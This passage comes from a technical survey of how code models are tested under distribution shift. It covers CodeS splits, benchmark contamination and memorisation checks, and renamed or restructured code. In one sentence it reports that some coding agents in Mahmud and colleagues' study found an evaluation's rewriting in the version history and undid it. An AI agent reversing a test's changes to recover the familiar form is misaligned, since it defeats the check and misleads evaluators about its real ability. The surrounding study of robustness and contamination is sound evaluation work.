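*CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tests both kinds of shift on the same task, in which a model has to recognise which contest problem a program solves. One data set, Python75, came from 200,462 accepted solutions to 75 problems on the contest site AtCoder. Two others, one with 800 Python problems and one with 250 Java problems, came from the existing collection CodeNet.

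Hu and colleagues tested the author shift by holding out the solutions of randomly selected programmers, and the time shift by holding out the newest solutions to each problem. Both count as natural in the scheme of Hupkes and colleagues, while the other two shifts are artificial partitions of natural code. For the token shift, Hu and colleagues held out programs with unusual token frequencies. For the syntax-tree shift, they compared the grammatical structure of all solutions to a problem and held out those with the greatest average distance from the rest.

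The table gives accuracy on in-distribution test data, then on the held-out data, for a small convolutional network trained from scratch and for CodeBERT.

| Data | Split | Convolutional network | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python75 | random | 96.9% → 97.0% | 98.4% → 98.3% |
| Python75 | author | 96.5% → 96.5% | 98.3% → 98.5% |
| Python75 | time | 97.5% → 92.6% | 98.1% → 99.4% |
| Python75 | token | 97.5% → 61.0% | 98.5% → 96.9% |
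| Python75 | syntax tree | 97.0% → 71.2% | 99.5% → 87.0% |
| Python800 | random | 77.9% → 78.4% | 96.5% → 96.7% |
| Python800 | author | 77.2% → 66.9% | 96.2% → 97.0% |
| Python800 | token | 79.3% → 53.8% | 97.4% → 89.9% |
| Python800 | syntax tree | 77.9% → 77.8% | 96.2% → 97.8% |

The convolutional network's score didn't drop on new authors in Python75 but fell 10.3 points in Python800, so the difficulty of author shift varies between datasets. The selection procedure may also have made the shift milder. Hu and colleagues selected the test programmers separately for each problem and don't mention excluding them from the training data for other problems. If they didn't, a programmer in the test set for one problem could have written training programs for another.

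CodeBERT lost far less accuracy, and even gained slightly under the author and time shifts. Hu and colleagues credit its pretraining on several programming languages, but that can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ordinary text, did nearly as well. Its accuracy on Python800 fell from 97.0% to 88.5% under the token shift. GraphCodeBERT, the third pretrained model, appears to have gained 1.6 points under the same shift, but both of its accuracy figures match CodeBERT's under the syntax-tree shift and are probably a copying error.

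The token shift may have put the small networks at a particular disadvantage. Hu and colleagues counted tokens with CodeNet's tokeniser, and the networks also came from CodeNet. If the networks used the same tokens, the split directly shifted the distribution of their inputs, whereas pretrained models break code into different fragments.

#### Why the constructed splits cost more

A split that maximises difference puts the unusual programs in the test set and leaves the typical ones for training and for the in-distribution test. This would create a gap even if training had no effect on it. Suppose that a model gets 95% of typical programs right and 70% of unusual ones, and that a fifth of all programs are unusual. On a random split it scores

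$$0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 70\%=90\%$$

on both test sets. Sorting the same programs by type gives scores of 95% and 70%. Taking the unusual programs out of the training data can then lower the second score further.

The CodeS results show signs of this sorting. On the Java data, the convolutional network's in-distribution accuracy was 84.2% for the random split but 89.0% for the token split, so the 23.2-point drop under the token shift is measured from an easier test. The drop is 18.6 points when measured from the random split's held-out score of 84.4%. That figure still includes any extra difficulty of the unusual programs, and separating that difficulty from the effect of the shift would require a mixed training set.

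However, test data that differ from the training data aren't always harder for a model. The syntax-tree split had almost no effect on the convolutional network on Python800. Larson and Shah (2026) report a more extreme case in *Splytters*, a software library with 31 ways of splitting data. On a set of film-review sentences, one split made training and test data so different that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy didn't fall. The split had mostly separated short sentences from long ones, and the model handled both equally well. On other text data sets, the library's splits lowered accuracy by up to 36.1 points, while its control splits changed it by no more than 0.5.

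Shi and colleagues reused the CodeS data in a 2026 study of representation drift. They also found that author and time shifts were mild and that the effect of the syntax-tree shift depended on the data set.

#### A shift with a guaranteed score of zero

CodeS has a fifth shift, which Hu and colleagues call "task". They trained on solutions to 65 of the Python75 problems and tested on solutions to the other ten. The convolutional network scored 0%, as any model with this design must, because it can only output one of the 65 training problems and the right answer is always one of the other ten.

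The result doesn't measure how well the model understands the new programs. Hu and colleagues sensibly used this shift mainly to test whether detectors could flag unfamiliar programs. Measuring generalisation to new problems would require a task without a fixed list of answers, such as matching a program with a description of the problem it solves.

### Choosing between them

A natural shift is better for estimating performance in use, as long as its boundary matches that use, while a constructed shift is better for identifying a cause. For example, a company that wants a search tool for next year's code should test on code written after the training data.

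Pairing a natural shift with a matching constructed test can help identify what causes a drop. Suppose a search model loses 8 points on newer code, and mixed training recovers nearly all of them. The developers suspect the cause is that some library functions have been renamed. They can replace only the old library names in the older test functions with the new ones and run the model again. If its score falls by about 8 points, the new names alone are enough to produce a drop of that size. If it hardly changes, the cause is probably something else. Causes can overlap, so the drops from separate constructed tests need not add up to the natural drop.

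If the names matter, the developers can add examples with the new names to the training data, then check whether the repair works in practice on newer code they haven't yet tested on. Koh and colleagues cite a similar success with images, in which training on artificially blurred pictures improved performance on real blurry photographs.

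## Shifts between pretraining and test data

Training on a mixture of old and new code can show how much of a drop in score comes from a lack of suitable data, but only for training that the experimenter controls. Most code models have also been pretrained, usually on data that their developers keep private. The meaning of a score therefore depends on which stages the data change between.

### What each locus can support

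A model pretrained on many languages, including Ruby, may be fine-tuned on Python code search and then tested on Ruby. Ruby is absent from the fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data. A high score therefore shows that the search skill transfers to a language the model saw in pretraining, but not that it would transfer to a new one.

Changing the training data of this model moves the shift to another stage, and the Ruby score then answers a different question.

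| Where the language changes | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | What the Ruby score is about | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to test | many languages, with Ruby | Python | the fine-tuning procedure | the same pretrained model, fine-tuned in another way |
| Pretraining to fine-tuning | many languages, without Ruby | Ruby | the pretraining corpus | a corpus with Ruby, followed by the same fine-tuning |
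| Pretraining to test | many languages, without Ruby | none | the finished model | the same model on a language from its corpus |
| Several at once | neither Python nor Ruby | Python | the whole process | versions that differ at one stage only |

The comparisons matter because a score from one model supports claims only about that model. Hupkes and colleagues found that most studies of fine-tuned models investigate whether the fine-tuning procedure produces models that generalise, and few are about a particular model. Evaluating a procedure requires testing several models.

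When the language changes at several stages, any of those changes could cause a low score. Suppose the model in the last row has an MRR of 0.40 on Ruby. Adding Ruby to its pretraining corpus raises this to 0.45, while fine-tuning on Ruby instead of Python raises it to 0.70. In that case, the lack of Ruby in the fine-tuning data lowered the score more than its lack in the pretraining data. Few researchers can run this experiment on a large model, because it requires repeating the pretraining.

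### Establishing that a test is new

Most people now use large models without fine-tuning them, so the shift that matters is the one between pretraining and test data. If the pretraining data are secret, researchers need other evidence that the test items are new to the model.

Code written after a model's training cut-off can't have been in its training data, so the code's date is the simplest evidence that the model hasn't seen it. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no stated cut-off for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. Some developers give a separate date for each training stage. The pretraining data of Nemotron 3 Ultra end in September 2025, but its post-training data run to May 2026. Anthropic's current models have a stated cut-off of June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer tasks. For a model with no stated cut-off, the release date is a safe substitute if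 the developer hasn't updated the model since and the model can't search the web during the test. Even then, a new contest problem may be a reworded old one.

Test sets built from private or newly written code don't rely on a model's training cut-off date. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote engineering tasks set in unfamiliar codebases, along with the grading criteria, instead of collecting old bug fixes from GitHub. Writing tasks this way is expensive, and they stay new only until they enter a model's training data. A newly written task may also have a well-known solution.

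The training data for a few models, such as Olmo 3, is public, so researchers can search it for the test items. An exact search misses paraphrases and translated solutions, such as a Python solution rewritten in Ruby. Finding a copy also doesn't show how much it helped the model. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed an experiment in which researchers pretrained models on a corpus containing a known number of copies of benchmark questions. In a model with 8 billion parameters, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. The questions were not about code, so the figures may differ for programs.

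N-gram overlap catches copies with small changes, by looking for shared runs of $n$ tokens. Without access to the training data, researchers can compare a model's output with the reference solution instead. *E2E-SWE* (2026) did this for 186 tasks in which a model builds a whole codebase from a specification. If $G_{12}$ and $R_{12}$ are the collections of all 12-token runs in the generated and reference code, the overlap is

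$$\frac{|G_{12}\cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}.$$

Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% overlap on 30 tasks and 75% on 13, with a maximum of 98%. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. High overlap is strong evidence of memorisation, since two programmers working from the same specification would be unlikely to write such long stretches of identical code. Low overlap is weaker evidence against memorisation, because even copied code scores zero if a renamed variable occurs at least once in every 12 tokens, which leaves no matching run long enough to count.

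Statistical tests check the model's behaviour for signs that a test item was in its training data, such as unusually high probabilities for the item's exact wording. Many of these tests need token probabilities, which *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out are unavailable for most models behind a commercial interface. Zhang and Stadie also cite evidence that tests for whether a particular text was in a pretraining corpus do little better than chance. Some had seemed to work only because they were detecting that the "seen" texts were older than the "unseen" ones.

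*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes CoDeC, a test that uses a model's response to examples placed in its prompt. CoDeC clearly detected contamination in a model whose training mixture was known. On benchmarks with a new edition every year, median CoDeC scores for six models were 5 to 15 points lower for editions after the cut-off. This result is weaker evidence because the editions may also differ in other ways.

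Developers also can't detect memorisation from their own training curves. In *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021) trained code models of that period on data with random errors added to the labels or programs. The models learned nonsensical labels, which they could only do by memorising them, and the training curves were almost identical to those for the real labels.

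### Contest problems with dates

LiveCodeBench records when each of its contest problems was published, so that evaluators can use only those published after a model's cut-off. Its developers planned to keep adding problems, but according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the latest release as of July 2026 was still version 6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. For a model with a June 2026 cut-off, all of these problems were published before the cut-off.

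The benchmark has also become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page with 90.52% on 1 September 2026, and the company says there that it no longer runs the benchmark on new models. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) is harder and draws its problems from Codeforces and two major programming contests. Its developers also planned to update it continuously.

LiveCodeBench remains useful for studying older models. Researchers usually compare a model's scores before and after its cut-off and treat a drop as a sign of contamination. Zhang and Stadie show that this can mislead. They tested five models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cut-offs, so none could have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately knows more about events close to its cut-off, and this advantage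 fades with time. Scores on contest problems may also drop because the later problems are harder.

Their remedy is to subtract the drop of a control model whose own cut-off isn't near the date in question. If $A$ is accuracy, the estimated effect is

$$\hat J=(A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}})_{\text{target}}-(A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}})_{\text{control}}.$$

Harder problems should lower both models' scores, so this effect roughly cancels. On LiveCodeBench problems from within 160 days of each cut-off, the estimate was 9.0 points for GPT-4o (cut-off October 2023) and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024). Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates tested. GPT-4o's result held up when Zhang and Stadie allowed for the difficulty of the problems, but Claude's became marginal.

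They found no such effect in four models with cut-offs later in 2024. The estimates for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 were close to zero, and DeepSeek-V3's estimate of 5.1 points could be due to chance. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points. Memorisation should not produce a negative value of that size, so the controls were probably a poor match for GPT-5. These results don't rule out memorisation in the newer models, because the method detects only a change at the cut-off. A model that had memorised a few problems from every month before the cut-off would show a small jump or none.

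Rewording problems can also hide contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still applied. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on original problems released after their training cut-offs than on earlier ones, but this decline disappeared on the rewritten versions.

Zhang and colleagues took 40 scientific papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 and produced two questions about each, a fill-in-the-blank question copied from the abstract and a question written by a language model. They then estimated which training documents had most influenced OLMo 2's answers. The paper itself ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. A suite of rewritten problems can therefore have similar scores before and after the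 training cut-off even when the original problems were in the training data.

The split date must also be later than the model's training cut-off. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) split 1,000 data-science tasks at June 2024 and found an average drop of only 3.5% on the newer ones. But it used the same date for all 16 models, including GPT-5.4, whose cut-off is August 2025 according to Zhang and Stadie. Tasks from the second half of 2024 could easily be in that model's training data, so the small drop is no evidence against contamination in its case. Only 96 of the tasks were newer, and *DSEffi-Bench* treats the comparison as a sensitivity check.

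### Bug fixes from public repositories

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. Its repair must pass tests that the model can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers checked. The bugs and fixes are public, and most are several years old.

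OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recite details of the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests required details that the task didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Remembering the original fix can therefore help a model pass tests that a different working solution may fail.

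OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases. It has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. The best score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Reciting a fix proves that a model has seen it, but doesn't show how much that exposure raises the model's score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first gave models the task identifier and progressively more of the bug report, without the code. Human judges found signs of specific recall in more than 65% of the tasks for every model, and recall of the fix or the tests themselves in more than 18%.

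They then disguised the repositories by rewording the bug report, replacing the project's own names, reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the bug, all without changing what the program did. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but this was measured only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. In the three models tested on all 500 tasks, replacing names caused most of the drop. Rewording the bug report alone lowered scores by at most 2 points.

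The score on Verified may have dropped partly because the new names were worse as well as unfamiliar. "QuerySet", for example, could become "LedgerSuite", which would confuse anyone. Chen and colleagues therefore made the same changes to 110 tasks that date from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%. This supports memorisation as the cause, but the test was small. The model solved 19 of the 110 tasks, so a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

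*Cross-Context Verification* cites a comparison in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks but at most 53% of tasks from other repositories. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 159 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and a similar Java benchmark. It found that closed models did significantly worse on the tasks it judged uncontaminated. When a developer had not published a training cut-off, it assumed the cut-off was three months before the model's release, so it may have misclassified some tasks.

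Not every repair benchmark shows the problem. In *DDBench* (2026), which covers bugs in distributed systems, success did not depend on how recent the bug was or how popular its repository was. Of 155 successful repairs that overlapped with the official fix and could be analysed, 38 were logically equivalent to it, and most of the others overlapped only in part. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between successful code reorganisations and the originals. Neither result rules out that models were helped by memory in subtler ways, such as remembering which file to change.

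The most recent evidence points to more contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) compares 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with modified versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the modified tasks, although modifying a task can also make it harder. The paper also reports possible signs that models had been exposed to requirements found only in a benchmark's hidden tests, in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. It reports that test sets have entered the pretraining data of base models too, so starting from a model without post-training is no longer a safe way to avoid them.

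### Contamination that looks like a generalisation gap

Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is. In a generalisation suite, it can also make a model seem to transfer worse than it does, if the training data included the familiar test set but not the unfamiliar one.

Suppose that a model can solve 60% of new problems in both Python and Ruby. It has seen the answers to 40% of the Python test, and solves 95% of those problems, but it has seen none of the Ruby test. Its Python score is then

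$$0.4\times 95\%+0.6\times 60\%=74\%,$$

and its Ruby score is 60%. The 14-point gap looks like a failure to transfer to Ruby, but more Ruby training would be the wrong remedy. Diera and colleagues raised the same possibility for the low scores on StatCodeSearch, whose scripts don't come from GitHub.

The way to check is to compare old and new items within the same language and domain. In the example, the model also scores 60% on the new Python problems, so the gap to Ruby disappears. If the model were really worse at Ruby, the gap would remain on new problems.

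The old and new items should come from the same source and be of the same kind. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that comparing an older benchmark with a newer one also changes the tasks, so the difference doesn't isolate memorisation. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks, a gap of almost 30 points. Disguising the old tasks lowered its score by only 11 points, and much of the remaining gap may be because the new tasks are harder.

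*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores on problems from before and after its cut-off in each of four languages. In Java, the model solved 52.0% of the earlier problems but only 32.8% of the later ones. Its Scala score dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%, while its OCaml and Haskell scores were low on both sets and hardly changed. Java's lead over Scala therefore shrank from 16.2 to 11.2 percentage points, and its lead over OCaml and Haskell shrank by more. A transfer test that used only the earlier problems would have shown larger gaps between the languages.

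The study attributes the falls to possible contamination, which fits the small amount of OCaml and Haskell in pretraining corpora. But Java and Scala lost similar proportions of their scores (37% and 40%), which could also happen if the later problems were harder. A score that starts low also has little room to fall. Running a control model with a different cut-off on the same problems, as Zhang and Stadie did, would help separate the two explanations.

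*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends LiveCodeBench's dated problems to more programming languages, which makes this kind of check easier to set up. Each problem must keep its original date in every language, because a model trained on the Python solution can reuse the algorithm in the Ruby version.

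## Testing and measuring covariate shift

A test item's date can show whether a model could have seen it before, but not which features of the item the model relies on. To find that out, researchers rewrite items with known answers in ways that keep the answers correct. The task and programming language stay the same and only the input changes, so any drop in score beyond chance variation between runs is due to the rewriting.

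Take this five-line function, with the description "Add up the positive numbers in a list":

```python
def sum_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        total += max(number, 0)
    return total
```

### Renamed identifiers

The most common change replaces the programmer's names with placeholders:

```python
def func(arg_0):
    arg_1 = 0
    for arg_2 in arg_0:
        arg_1 += max(arg_2, 0)
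    return arg_1
```

This removes the words "sum", "positive" and "numbers", which nearly repeat the description. A model now has to rely on the loop, the addition and the call to `max`, which keeps its name because it is a Python built-in.

Renaming can break a program. For example, code elsewhere may call `sum_positive(numbers=[1, 2])`, which fails if `numbers` has been renamed. Shen and colleagues therefore rename only what the snippet defines, change every reference consistently, and leave out names that affect how the program finds or calls other code. They then check that the syntax trees before and after are identical except for the renamed tokens. Unlike unit tests, this check doesn't depend on the choice of inputs.

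They also compared placeholder names with similar words and with names taken from an unrelated function. The table shows the MRR for code search.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Another function's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.931 | 0.842 | 0.728 | 0.371 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.458 |
| OpenAI Text-embedding-3 | 0.915 | 0.781 | 0.722 | 0.472 |

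Placeholders test how well a model performs without informative names, and borrowed names, taken from another function, test whether it relies on names over the code. In a separate test, models chose between the correct description and the description of the function that the names came from. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but only 76.1% of the time with borrowed names. It could evidently read the code well enough to choose correctly, but the misleading names still caused errors.

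As a control, Shen and colleagues asked models for the types of 317 variables whose types could be determined from the surrounding code. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about 3 points, in no consistent direction. This suggests that renaming does little harm when the name isn't needed, although the control changed only one name per program. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier.

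### Search in C and C++ without names

Wang and colleagues' CLARC benchmark applies the same idea to 1,245 queries about C and C++ functions. Language models wrote the queries under instructions not to use names from the code. A plain keyword search therefore reaches a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of only 0.08 to 0.16, even when the code keeps its original names. The better models score far higher, so they must do more than match words.

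Each cell below gives the MRR with original names, with placeholders such as `func_a`, and with random names that don't reveal whether something is a function or a variable.

| Model | Standard library only | Custom types | Custom helper functions, included in the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 0.869 / 0.842 / 0.807 | 0.921 / 0.772 / 0.694 | 0.854 / 0.586 / 0.612 |
| Nomic-emb-code | 0.862 / 0.840 / 0.728 | 0.916 / 0.677 / 0.482 | 0.649 / 0.342 / 0.261 |
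| OASIS | 0.865 / 0.837 / 0.787 | 0.883 / 0.689 / 0.602 | 0.635 / 0.361 / 0.305 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-large | 0.802 / 0.701 / 0.608 | 0.817 / 0.371 / 0.276 | 0.788 / 0.294 / 0.286 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.588 / 0.402 / 0.295 | 0.467 / 0.157 / 0.113 | 0.178 / 0.052 / 0.052 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on names rather than on what the code does. That seems too strong for the three best models on functions that use only the standard library, where they lost less than 0.03 with placeholders.

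The losses are much larger in the other two groups, but there the renaming may also have removed information that the query depends on. The models that wrote the queries were given the definitions of the custom types and helper functions. If a function's call to `parse_header(buf)` is renamed to `func_b(buf)` and the definition of `func_b` is missing, a reader can't tell that the function has anything to do with headers. In that case the input no longer determines the answer, so the shift isn't purely covariate.

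A second version of the helper-function test, which presents each function as a separate snippet without its helpers, supports this reading. Voyage-code-3 fell from 0.805 to 0.314 in this version, but only from 0.854 to 0.586 when the helpers were in the same snippet. A renaming test should therefore include the definitions that the answer depends on, or use only self-contained functions.

Training on renamed code didn't reliably help. CodeT5+'s score on standard-library functions with placeholders rose from 0.402 to 0.727, but training on code with ordinary names had already raised it to 0.702. OASIS's score barely changed on those functions, and it fell from 0.689 to 0.533 on functions with custom types and placeholders.

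### Rewritten syntax

A syntax test keeps the names and changes the structure, for instance by turning the `for` loop into a `while` loop:

```python
def sum_positive(numbers):
    total = i = 0
    while i < len(numbers):
        total += max(numbers[i], 0)
        i += 1
    return total
```

It removes a cue, the familiar shape of a summing loop. Both versions return the same total for a list of numbers, but only the original works on a set. The new version stops with an error because the items in a set have no positions. Unit tests that used only lists would not reveal this difference.

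*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how such problems multiply in a whole repository. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for text, where "+" joins two strings in order. A new call to Python's `next` goes wrong if the project defines its own `next`. Some programs inspect their own variables while running, so adding a line that otherwise does nothing can change their behaviour. Each case is rare, but a single rewritten repository can contain thousands of changes.

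Mahmud and colleagues used 14 kinds of rewriting, each with conditions for when it is safe. They applied each kind wherever it fitted in three Python projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which had the same outcome as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every rewritten repository before giving it to a model. They call the result evidence rather than proof, since tests cover only some of a program's behaviour.

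### Real queries in place of documentation

The third change replaces the code's description but not the code. Instead of "Add up the positive numbers in a list", the model receives something a person might type, such as "python sum only values above zero". Programmers tend to use the same words in a function and its documentation, and this change removes that overlap.

There is no new code to run, so human judges check that the function answers the query. They should also check the distractors, because search queries are often short and vague. If a query fits three of the candidates, two right answers count as wrong, and part of the drop would then come from the labels.

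CoSQA, the set of Bing queries in GenCodeSearchNet, also changes both the query and the code. Diera and colleagues report that its functions average 56 tokens, compared with 167 in the fine-tuning data. A cleaner test would search the same candidates twice for each function, once with its documentation and once with a real query.

### Five models, seven tasks and five shifts

The broadest recent comparison is the November 2026 study of representation drift by Shi and colleagues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART on ordinary training data, then tested each on ordinary and shifted test sets of equal size. The seven tasks were classifying programs by the problem they solve, detecting defects, detecting clones (pieces of code that do the same thing), searching for code, repairing it, translating it, and generating code for updated libraries. The shifts were in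 syntax, tokens, authors, time and language.

The table gives the lowest and highest change in score among the models, in percentage points, with MRR multiplied by 100. Only CodeT5 and PLBART were tested on the tasks that require writing code.

| Task and score | Data | Syntax | Tokens | Authors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | Java250 | −12.3 to −6.4 | −11.0 to −6.3 | −0.4 to 0.0 | – |
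| Classification, accuracy | Python75 | −15.7 to −12.6 | −4.6 to −1.7 | +0.4 to +0.5 | +1.1 to +1.6 |
| Classification, accuracy | Python800 | +1.2 to +2.1 | −9.9 to −8.2 | −0.4 to +1.2 | – |
| Defect detection, F1 | Devign (C) | −0.6 to +3.3 | −8.6 to −0.8 | – | – |
| Clone detection, F1 | BigCloneBench (Java) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −4.9 to −1.5 | – | – |
| Search, MRR | CodeSearchNet Java | −0.2 to +0.2 | −19.6 to −11.9 | – | – |
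| Search, MRR | CodeSearchNet Python | −1.2 to −0.6 | −41.4 to −30.4 | – | – |
| Repair, exact match | Bugs2Fix (Java), two sets | −10.9 to −6.9 | −5.8 to −2.1 | – | – |
| Generation, pass@1 | CodeUpdateArena (Python) | – | – | – | −5.9 to +2.4 |

In Python search, the token shift lowered scores by 30.4 to 41.4 points, while the syntax shift lowered them by about one. That fits the evidence that search models rely on names. In repair, the syntax shift lowered scores more than the token shift did. Exact-match scoring may exaggerate the effect of syntax, since BLEU fell by at most 3.9 points under the same shift.

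The classification results under syntax shift can't be compared directly with the one-point loss in search, because the test sets were built differently. For the other tasks with a syntax or token shift, Shi and colleagues rewrote each test item, so the original and shifted sets contain the same programs in two forms. For classification, they used the splits from CodeS, which hold out different programs with unusual syntax or tokens. The loss of up to 15.7 points on Python75 and the gain of up to 2.1 on Python800 therefore include any difference in how hard the held-out programs are.

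A single score can also hide a large change. Under the syntax shift, CodeBERT flagged far more functions as defective. Its recall, the share of real defects it found, rose by 36.6 points, while its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, fell by 18.1. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its F1 for defect detection fell by only 0.2 points.

#### A language shift that probably changes the task

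The largest drops in the study, 64.3 to 67.7 points of exact match, come from its "language shift" in translation between Java and C#. Shi and colleagues say they took samples "in two translation directions" but don't explain exactly how they built the shifted set. Every model scored 0% on that set, which is what would happen if they trained a model to translate Java into C# and then tested it on translating C# into Java.

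Results from further training also suggest that the direction was reversed. When CodeT5 was trained on the shifted samples, its exact match on them rose from 0% to 41%, while its score in the original direction fell from 64.3% to 0%. If the direction was reversed, the correct output changed along with the input, so this is a full shift and a poor measure of how well a model handles an unfamiliar language.

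#### Repairing the drop

Shi and colleagues also tried to recover the lost performance by training on 80% of the shifted data, and they tested on the rest. In Python search, CodeT5's MRR on shifted code rose from 0.340 to about 0.716. More surprisingly, its MRR on ordinary code rose from 0.644 to 0.813, which they describe as positive transfer.

Test-set leakage could also explain this result. The shifted search items are rewritten copies of the ordinary test items. If the adaptation data came from those copies, as the description suggests, the model trained on lightly rewritten versions of most of the ordinary test set. The "before" score for shifted code also covers the whole shifted set, while the "after" score covers only a fifth of it. If the pool of candidates shrank too, ranking would be easier in the "after" test.

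Shi and colleagues choose training data using the model's internal vectors. In settings where every score fell, the vectors for matching ordinary and shifted code were less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.940 compared with 0.982 elsewhere. Their method puts more of the hard groups in the training set and more of the easy ones in the validation set. It raised RoBERTa's MRR on shifted Python from 0.574 to 0.662, but an easier validation set could produce some of that gain. They acknowledge that their gains may be optimistic because they used the evaluation data repeatedly when searching for good settings.

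All five models are small and appeared between 2019 and 2021. The study leaves out the large generative models that most programmers now use.

### Newer models on rewritten code

Comparable tests of newer models mostly cover other tasks. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested models on predicting what short Python functions return. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 99.2% on the original functions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4% after renaming and 95.8% after syntax changes, while GPT-5.2 fell to about 76% after either change.

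Renaming may not have caused GPT-5.2's drop. When Spiess and colleagues left the programs unchanged but added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, its score also dropped to 76%. With that prompt, it did equally well on the original inputs and on new ones. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to reach 99% only when the program, the input and the prompt all keep their published form. Memorisation of a public benchmark could produce this pattern, but the study doesn't test for it.

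Mahmud and colleagues studied agents, which search a repository, edit files and run tests over many steps. For each of 54 bug-fixing tasks, they ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Each agent combined one of two sets of tools with one of four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Across the 16 combinations of model, tools and benchmark, the success rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in six.

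No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with one set of tools and 5.2 with the other. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop. Some agents noticed that the code looked odd, found the rewriting in the version history and undid it. Test designers can prevent this by removing the history.

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, autumn 2026) covers the newest models. It tested agents based on GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.2 and four other models on finding known flaws in C and C++ programs. Average success was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% after standard changes such as renaming, and 19.1% after changes modelled on what programmers do in real projects, such as moving repeated lines into a helper function. Zhu and colleagues checked the rewritten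 programs with the programs' test suites and with inputs generated over 48 hours.

Both agent studies used tasks that one of the agents had already solved in their original form. If success depends partly on the exact form of the code, this selection favours the originals, and even a rewrite that is no harder on average will appear to lower the success rate. But the selection can't explain why realistic changes lowered success more than standard ones, because both started from the same tasks.

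#### Counting the answers that change

Average accuracy can rise even when many correct answers become wrong. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), models wrote checks for chip designs. Renaming raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points, yet 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong. A suite built from pairs should report this share as well as the average. Since models often give different answers to the same question, it should also report how many answers change between two runs on the originals.

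The choice of score also affects whether a test detects failures under covariate shift. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, renaming local variables cut pass@10 by between 50.5% and 57.3% but hardly changed CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares program structure.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of code

When two data sets don't come in pairs, researchers often begin by measuring how different the inputs are. If token $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of one set and $q_k$ of the other, the total variation distance is

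$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k|p_k-q_k|.$$

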